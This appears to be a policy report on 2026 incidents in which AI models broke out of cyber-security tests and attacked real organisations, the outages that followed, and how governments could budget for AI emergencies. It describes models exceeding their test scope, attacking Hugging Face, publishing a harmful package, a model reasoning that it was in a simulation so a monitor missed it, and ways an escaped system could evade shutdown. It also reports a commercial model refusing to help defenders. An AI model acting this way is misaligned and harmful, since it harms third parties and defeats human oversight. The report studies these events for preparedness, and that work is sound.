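In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models got into real systems during exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the exercises had a live internet connection, although Claude was told there was none. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems during Irregular's tests.

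Two other cases began differently. In one, OpenAI's models escaped from a test the company was running through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In the other, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given internet access to the models it was testing.

| Test | When the intrusion happened | How people found it | What ended it |
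|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test | July, over about five days | Hugging Face and OpenAI each noticed unusual activity | Hugging Face's security team stopped it |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | January, and from April onwards | Anthropic searched old test records in July and August | Differed from case to case |
| Google, with Irregular | May | Irregular told Google in late July | Google says the model stopped by itself |
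| AISI | 25 to 28 July | Security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system | Staff ended the tests |

Most of these discoveries followed from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face (OpenAI, 2026). On 23 July Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all its cyber-security tests (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It had found three cases by 24 July, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations affected. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about another intrusion (OpenAI, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, 2026).

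The companies acted within days once they started looking, but some of the intrusions were already months old. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed the January case. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The victims often failed to notice the intrusions too. Two of the three organisations that Claude had entered were unaware of it, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third at the end of July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a list of such incidents, reports that the Wikimedia Foundation found unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents only when it investigated. Some of the activity had apparently begun in May, and Willison wrote about the finding in October. Other organisations may have missed similar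 activity.

### What limited the damage

AISI responded fastest. According to its *Incident Report*, its security staff saw the unusual data on the morning of 28 July, and within about an hour they had ended the tests and isolated the machines. They were using general security monitoring, which was not designed for AI tests. But nobody was watching the tests as they ran, so the models had already been acting on the open internet for up to three days.

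AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alarm. Only two of the 19 unsanctioned actions involved an OpenAI model, but the notification was still slow, because a developer is well placed to check whether the same model is misbehaving in tests run by others.

Ordinary precautions by outsiders also helped. In AISI's most serious case, a model tried to persuade a volunteer software project to accept harmful code, and a person on the project refused it. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude published a harmful package in a public software library. The library's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used it to get further into the company's network.

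An internal Anthropic model stopped its attack on its own after concluding that the target was real, and Google says Gemini did the same in all three of its cases, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026). This safeguard is unreliable, because when Anthropic reran its model from earlier points in the same test, the model usually kept attacking.

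### A test that reached the real world by mistake

Anthropic had prepared for related dangers. In April 2026, before it knew of any intrusion, it made security a company-wide priority and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Their work included reducing access to model weights and customer data. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. For evaluations, it had relied largely on a single precaution, setting up the test environment correctly.

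AISI had considered and accepted the risk of giving earlier, weaker models internet access. It says it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved. In August, OpenAI promised to review how it sets the scope of outside tests, when a test must stop, and whom testers should notify. These are basic parts of any incident plan, so the promise suggests that OpenAI's existing arrangements were limited.

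The organisations had planned mainly for thieves stealing models and customers misusing them. Neither scenario covered an AI model attacking third parties during a legitimate test, much as Britain's scenarios for influenza and SARS had not covered Covid-19. The attacker was unexpected, but its methods were often familiar. Claude used basic techniques in Anthropic's first three cases, so ordinary security staff could respond without a plan specific to AI. The Hugging Face attack was much more sophisticated, but the company's security team stopped it too.

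One faulty arrangement at Irregular affected four AI companies, which is a reason to share news of such failures quickly. Google did not publicly disclose its cases until The Wall Street Journal asked about them in September. The company argued that disclosure was unnecessary because the model had caused no harm and had disconnected when it discovered the mistake. *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo M R, 2026) reports that Google compared this to a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws.

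The comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties have agreed to be tested. Harmless incidents can also be useful warnings, and Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had gone public. However, Google had learned of the intrusions from Irregular, so the firm that ran the tests already knew about the fault. Google's silence therefore probably did more to keep officials and the public uninformed than to leave the fault uncorrected.

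Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, and told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account after investigating. Two days later, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to ask when Meta had detected the intrusion, when it had told the victim, and whether it had told any federal agency. A senator should not have had to ask for these basic facts, but even California's reporting law did not cover the OpenAI hack (see the previous section).

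### Changes to testing

Anthropic paused outside cyber-security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. When it resumed the tests, it had software that blocks an attempt to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to:

- keep tests off the internet by default, and check this before each one
- tell the model which systems it may and may not attack
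- make sure that the exercise has a solution
- monitor the test while it runs

AISI made similar changes and began checking its past tests for incidents it might have missed. It will now require staff to justify internet access each time. Google also changed its procedures.

Clear instructions will probably help, but AISI's instructions did not keep the models inside the exercise. They named the networks that the models were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not say how the models could use the internet.

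Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. But another monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the case of the harmful package, because Claude repeatedly said it was in a simulation and the monitor concluded that nothing real was at stake. AISI's alarm had depended on data leaving the building's systems, which is harder for a model to explain away.

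AISI's investigation of itself comes closest to an official review. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its cases for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and records. AISI also planned a METR review. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess how its models had behaved.

### The outages of 11 to 17 November

No one has found such a common source for the November failures. The table lists the main ones, as described in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). United Airlines and the hotel company Marriott also had failures.

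| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools | A server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The network behind air traffic control | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some customers' transactions | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store and other services | An internal update |
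| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Maintenance |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage. How suspicious a cluster like this is depends on how often such failures normally happen. If they occur independently and average three a week, seven or more will fall in the same week once or twice a year. If they average two a week, this will happen about once every four years. Reporters are also more likely to cover a small failure just after a large one.

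AI may have contributed indirectly. In October, researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this patching had caused the NSA's outage because some systems did not restart properly. An earlier version of the article by Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that Senator Mark Warner saw "good reason to believe" the disruptions were side effects of making systems safer. This explanation is well supported for the NSA but not for the other organisations.

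### Responding before the cause is known

The FAA stopped departures and later let flights resume without having settled on a cause. The day after the stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the outage on a faulty router during routine maintenance (Boggs, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*, 2026). By 16 November, officials were also considering human error and an installation problem (EconoTimes, *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). On 20 November, a week after the failure, the head of the FAA had not yet announced the root cause but expected to do so (Gunn, *FAA to announce root cause of outage that led ground stoppage*, 2026).

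| Event | Could begin before anyone knew the cause | Depended on a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Blocking the intruder and reconstructing its actions | Withdrawing the OpenAI model, correcting the flaw it had escaped through |
| AISI's tests | Ending the tests, isolating machines | Redesigning the tests |
| FAA failure | Stopping departures | Preventing a repeat |
| NSA outage | Using other means of communication | Deciding how quickly to install further patches |

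Early action was easiest where stopping was safe. AISI lost some testing time when it ended its tests. The FAA's decision to stop flights was far more disruptive, and airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. But an aircraft on the ground is safe whatever has gone wrong with the network. The previous halt of this length followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, so officials used much the same measure against terrorism and a technical fault. Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase had no equivalent option, because their customers needed the services that had failed. These companies would have to prepare by setting up a second way to send messages or payments.

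Diagnosing an outage matters most when different causes call for opposite responses. Engineers may want to remove a patch that caused an outage and install the next one more slowly, but if an attacker caused the outage, removing the patch could let the attacker back in. Delaying patches is also dangerous. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI to study patches and find the weaknesses those patches correct.

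The cause can also determine how much needs to change. In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models. By September, after rerunning parts of the tests, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had misread evidence in ways that let them continue. Sealing the test environment would deal with the operational failure, but changing the models' behavior requires changes to training. Anthropic could safely take this long to reach its conclusion because it had already stopped the tests.

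Officials also have to tell the public something before they know what caused a failure. On the day of the FAA failure, the White House said there was no indication of a "nefarious act", according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). This was useful to know, but officials could not rule out an attack while engineers were still looking for the cause. Reassurance had limited success, since the cluster of failures set off panic buying, according to Mathis's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (2026).

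The FAA's inquiry focused on telecommunications sites in Arkansas and Texas, and Duffy asked Congress for money to modernise air traffic control. Microsoft did not say what its original network fix was for, and the other companies gave the Associated Press no further detail about their failures. Other organisations therefore had little to check their own systems against, whereas AISI had published a technical report on its incident within about a week.

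## Dividing effort between general capacity and plans for particular AI emergencies

Officials preparing for AI emergencies can spend money on staff, communications and authority that would help in almost any crisis, or on plans for one kind of AI emergency. The published proposals recommend both but offer little guidance on dividing a budget between them. A simple model can show what the best split depends on, though its numbers are illustrative because nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

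### A model with four scenarios

Suppose that, if an AI emergency happens, there is a 30 per cent chance that it will be biological misuse, 30 per cent a cyberattack, 15 per cent loss of control and 25 per cent something planners have not listed. Each would cause the same loss, set here at 100. One unit of general capacity cuts the loss from any emergency by 25 per cent. For the same price, officials can buy a specific plan, including the equipment and training it requires, that cuts the loss from its own scenario by 50 per cent and does nothing in the others.

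| Scenario | Chance | Expected loss | Saving from general capacity | Saving from the scenario's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 0.30 | 30 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Cyberattack | 0.30 | 30 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Loss of control | 0.15 | 15 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Something unlisted | 0.25 | 25 | 6.25 | No plan exists |
| Total | 1.00 | 100 | 25 | |

General capacity saves 25 on average, compared with 15 for the best specific plan. Each specific plan works twice as well as general capacity in the listed scenario it was written for, but there is a 70 per cent chance that the emergency will be a different one from the one officials planned for.

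The first unit of general capacity probably covered the most useful staff and equipment, so a second would help less. Suppose it cuts the remaining expected loss of 75 by only 8 per cent, saving 6. A biological plan would halve the 22.5 that remains from biological misuse, saving 11.25, so it is the better choice. On these assumptions, officials should buy the biological and cyber plans next, then the loss-of-control plan, and only then more general capacity.

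If the damage from loss of control were 1,000 instead of 100, the total expected loss would rise to 235. General capacity would prevent a quarter of that, or 58.75. The loss-of-control plan would prevent half of the 150 expected from loss of control, or 75, so officials should buy the plan first.

The rule behind these results is short. General capacity saves a fraction *g* of the total expected loss, and a plan saves a fraction *s* of the expected loss from its own scenario. The plan is the better first purchase when:

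scenario's share of total expected loss > *g* ÷ *s*

Here *g* ÷ *s* is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5, so a scenario must account for more than half of the expected loss. Loss of control accounted for 15 per cent at a cost of 100 and 64 per cent at 1,000. Its share reaches one half at a cost of about 567.

The choice also depends on prices. If a plan costs half as much as a unit of general capacity, its scenario needs only a 25 per cent share to justify the plan, and the biological and cyber scenarios already have 30 per cent each. Writing a plan is much cheaper than employing nurses and engineers all year, but a document alone is unlikely to halve a loss, and vaccines or tested shutdown equipment are expensive.

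*Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025) applies a far more detailed budget model to Iowa's emergency agency. If projects are less effective than expected, the best budget includes more of the cheaper projects that help with several hazards. This is a reason to be cautious about AI-specific measures, most of which have never been used in a real emergency.

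### What to do when nobody knows the chances

The order of purchases can depend on small differences in probability. If loss of control would cause 1,000 units of damage and every other emergency 100, the loss-of-control plan should come before general capacity only when the chance of loss of control is above about 9 per cent. Experts' estimates of AI risks differ by much more than 6 percentage points.

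Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid using probabilities in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They collected scenarios that differed as much as possible and asked whether each government capability would help in each one, much as Davis had proposed for defence. They then compared several rules for choosing capabilities, including one that counted every capability that would help without doing serious harm and another that counted only those that would change the course of the crisis.

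Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of these rules. When only decisive capabilities counted, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32 per cent, the highest figure. The result of the four-scenario model reverses for a similar reason, since a measure that helps a little in every scenario can rank below one that matters enormously in a few.

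The study was a pilot. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, with at most two ratings each, and they do not put much weight on the exact ranking. Leaving out probabilities does not entirely remove the problem, because each scenario then counts equally and the weighting depends on which scenarios are chosen.

### Plans that fail without general capacity

The model so far doesn't account for how much a plan depends on general capacity. A plan for data centres to disconnect a dangerous system is useless if officials can't reach the operators or have no authority over them. Before Hurricane Katrina, Louisiana had detailed draft plans but too few buses and no communications that would survive the storm.

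If a specific plan does not reduce harm by itself, officials should build general capacity first, even when loss of control would cause harm of 1,000. Adding the plan second then reduces harm by 56.25, compared with 14.1 for another unit of general capacity. The first unit of general capacity and the plan together reduce harm by 115.

There are also cases in between. Suppose a plan keeps a fraction *q* of its effect when general capacity is missing. It should come first only when:

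scenario's share of total expected loss > *g* ÷ (*q* × *s*)

With loss of control at 1,000, general capacity should come first if the plan would lose more than about 22 per cent of its effect without that capacity. A plan that would lose more than half of its effect should never come first, even if its scenario accounts for all of the expected loss.

Mengesha and colleagues found that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, with no substitute for any of the 12, whereas biological scenarios required few. If each of the 12 had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance of all 12 working would be 28 per cent. Raising each to 98 per cent would increase the combined chance to 78 per cent. A government preparing for loss of control may therefore gain more from finding its weakest capability than from improving its strongest.

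Governments were also less able to improvise in loss-of-control scenarios. The gap between what a scenario required and what a competent government could put together at the time was 62 per cent for loss of control, compared with 38 per cent for biological and 36 per cent for cyber scenarios.

### Pooled reserves

General capacity is often cheaper than separate preparations because several places, or several kinds of emergency, can share one reserve. Suppose four cities each expect to need 100 extra nurses in a bad month, with a standard deviation of 20. If each city keeps a safety margin of two standard deviations, or 40 nurses, the four margins total 160.

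If the cities' needs are independent, a bad month in one will often be a mild month in another. The standard deviation of their combined need is therefore 40, which is twice that of one city (the square root of four). A shared reserve needs a margin of 80 nurses, half the combined margin of four separate reserves. The cities still need the 400 nurses they use on average, so the total falls from 560 to 480.

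The saving shrinks if the cities tend to have bad months together. For four equal demands with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair:

pooled margin ÷ separate margins = √((1 + 3*ρ*) ÷ 4)

The ratio is 0.5 at a correlation of 0 and 0.88 at 0.7, where pooling saves only 12 per cent of the margin. At a correlation of 1, all four cities peak together and the shared reserve needs the full 160 nurses.

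Pooling also saves less when extreme demands are fairly common. The half-size margin assumes that demand follows a normal distribution, in which very large values are extremely rare. In *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*, Bimpikis and Markakis derived the saving for distributions in which such values are more likely. They measure this with a number, *α*, which is 2 for a normal distribution and lower when extremes are more common. With four demands and an *α* of 1.5, the pooled margin is 63 per cent of the separate margins combined. Their evidence comes from sales of books, films and shoes, but the sizes of epidemics and cyberattacks probably vary at least as much.

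Getting supplies to people can matter more than the correlation between regions' peaks in demand. Huang, Araz and colleagues (*Stockpiling Ventilators for Influenza Pandemics*, 2017) calculated how Texas should divide ventilators between a central store and eight regions. Influenza peaks in the regions had a correlation of about 0.7. The researchers assumed that one in five centrally stored ventilators would go to waste, for example because hospital staff did not know how to use that model. For a mild pandemic, they recommended 272 ventilators, with only 12 in the central store.

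Lowering the correlation to 0.55 raised the central share only from 4.4 to 7 per cent. When the researchers assumed that almost no centrally stored ventilators would go to waste, the best plan was to store all ventilators centrally. Their model probably undervalues pooling, because it does not allow for moving a ventilator to another region after the first region's peak.

Two studies from the first months of Covid-19 differed on how much American states could gain by lending each other ventilators. *From predictions to prescriptions* (2020) found that states could eliminate shortages without sharing more than 10 per cent of their supply at any time. The harder cases in *A Model of Supply-Chain Decisions for Resource Sharing* (2020) assumed that other patients were using three-quarters of the ventilators. This left states with little to lend, and sharing reduced the shortfall on the worst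 day only from 1,500–2,700 ventilators to 1,250–2,250. *A Global Sharing Mechanism of Resources* reports that sharing protective equipment works well when communities' epidemic peaks are far enough apart.

AI could make emergencies coincide more often, because organisations around the world run the same software. In 2026, AI agents used flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers, to break into 440 servers in 48 countries, belonging to 395 organisations (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*). Cities that all have to repair their own computers on the same day cannot lend each other engineers. They would do better to pool staff with organisations that use different software, or to keep larger reserves of their own.

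### Which capacities help in which emergency

The model treats general capacity as one thing that helps equally everywhere. Real capacities vary more, as this table shows.

| Capacity | Biological misuse | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Something unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge staff | Nurses, laboratory staff, contact tracers | Engineers to isolate and rebuild systems | Engineers, and people to run services by hand | Useful if their skills fit |
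| Independent communications | Helpful, though normal networks may still work | Essential if attackers control the normal network | Essential, because the system might read or forge messages | Probably useful |
| Decision authority | Quarantine, emergency approval of tests | Ordering disconnection | Ordering a shutdown, delaying reconnection | Useful if the law doesn't name particular threats |
| Power to suspend an AI service | Can stop further help to attackers, but not an outbreak | Useful unless attackers run their own copy | Essential, but only where the system is running | Useful only if AI is involved |
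| Medical supplies | Essential | Useful if hospital deliveries stop | Useful if power or transport fails | Often useful |

Independent communications and decision authority are probably the most general capacities, and decision authority costs little money. Surge staff are not fully interchangeable, since a nurse, for example, can't rebuild a server. A city that counts all its reserve staff as one general capacity will overestimate how many can help in a particular emergency.

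The power to suspend an AI service is the most specific item. It fits the finding by Mengesha and colleagues that containment of computing hardware, AI models, deployed systems and infrastructure was the one group of capabilities required only in the very worst scenarios. A government that already prepares for global catastrophes could therefore cover the worst AI scenarios by adding fairly few capabilities, though these may be difficult to build.

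Legislators have concentrated on who should have the power to shut down AI systems. A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress after the Hugging Face hack would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would use such powers and what they would shut down.

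Even a clear order might fail. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, studied whether American authorities could stop an escaped system by cutting its electricity, and concluded that they could not do so quickly within the law. They describe six increasingly drastic steps, each with its own way of failing:

1. Detect the problem, unless the system hides its activity.
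2. Disconnect it and cancel its passwords, unless it has accounts that nobody knows about.
3. Shut down the model, unless copies are running on other people's hardware.
4. Shut down the data centre, unless the operator refuses or is out of reach.
5. Force network companies to cut its connections, unless they miss one.
6. Cut power from the grid, unless the data centre has backup power.

In two recent cases, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so officials would have to search many smaller sites. They would need lists of sites, contacts at each one, and engineers who had tested the procedure. A new law giving someone the final decision would not solve these practical problems.

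### Speed

GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* reports that AI agents in the PaperCut campaign broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. No operations centre can open that quickly, so surge staff and emergency meetings can only reduce losses that come later.

In the version of the model in which every emergency costs 100, general capacity remains the best first purchase until almost 90 per cent of the loss in the cyberattack and loss-of-control scenarios happens before people can act. General capacity does nothing about that early loss, while an automatic measure in a specific plan keeps its full effect. But general capacity still helps with epidemics, which take weeks, and with many unlisted emergencies. Much of the harm from a cyberattack also comes afterwards, while hospitals and companies are working without their computers.

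How fast an emergency develops affects what a government should prepare first. If officials delegate authority in advance, an engineer on the night shift can disconnect a system without asking, which is more useful than a committee that meets within an hour. As in the incidents of 2026, this delegation works best where the system can be disconnected safely.

### Irreversible harm

Several organisations in earlier cases recovered from poor preparation. The Pentagon eventually bought mine-resistant vehicles, and Britain built up mass testing during 2020. Both acted late, and people died because of the delay, but both could still correct the mistake. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, they might not get that chance.

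If general capacity did nothing to reduce the loss from such an event, the loss-of-control plan would become the best first purchase once loss of control caused a loss of about 283, instead of 567. This assumes the plan would work. If it would not, the money would have to go to prevention, such as Gruetzemacher's proposal for hardware that lets autonomous machines act only with cryptographic authorisation from a person. He also warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on other devices, which could turn a recoverable emergency into a permanent one.

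### Opponents who adapt

So far the model has assumed that nobody chooses which emergency will happen. *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) models a defender who divides money between protection from terrorism, natural disasters and all hazards, while a terrorist decides how hard to attack. It compares cases where the defender moves first, the terrorist moves first, or both move at once. The order matters because a government that publishes its plans lets attackers respond to them.

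Attackers' ability to adapt usually strengthens the case for general capacity. Suppose the same people are behind the biological and cyber scenarios and will choose whichever attack does more damage. If officials buy only the biological plan, the attackers switch to a cyberattack and the plan saves nothing instead of 15. Buying both plans saves 30. General capacity still saves 25, because it reduces the damage from either attack and the attackers gain nothing by switching. Real attackers are less flexible, since a group of hackers may not know how to grow a pathogen, but AI could make switching easier.

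An AI system working against its operators could also defeat several safeguards at once. If four safeguards each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all four fail together only once in 10,000 emergencies. But a system that fed false data to everyone monitoring it could make all four fail for the same reason, and the chance of that might be closer to one in ten. Colgan and colleagues point out that such a system would try to make the safeguards fail together. General capacity is also vulnerable if every part of the response depends on one network or operations centre.

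A public warning about a software flaw might tell attackers where to look, whereas a flood warning does not make the flood worse. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who found that his AI agents could locate a flaw from a rough description of it, before a fix was public. Officials may therefore have to send some warnings privately first, which requires a list of trusted contacts and a secure way to reach them.

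### Responders who depend on AI

Emergency services that use AI every day could lose access to it during an emergency. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked it. A commercial AI model refused to help with the response, so the company turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Co-founder Thomas Wolf explained in an article, summarised in 鲍's *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, that the commercial model's safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker asking for help.

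Hugging Face specialises in AI, so its staff could switch to another model during an attack. A county emergency office probably could not, and it might not know which of its suppliers use the same AI service for translation, scheduling or sorting emergency calls.

A government order to suspend that service would cut off every county at once, so neighbouring counties could not cover for each other. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that such an order could disrupt organisations around the world and advises them to plan for it. Emergency services could do so by keeping a second model on their own machines and holding some drills without any AI. The drills would also prepare staff for an ordinary outage.
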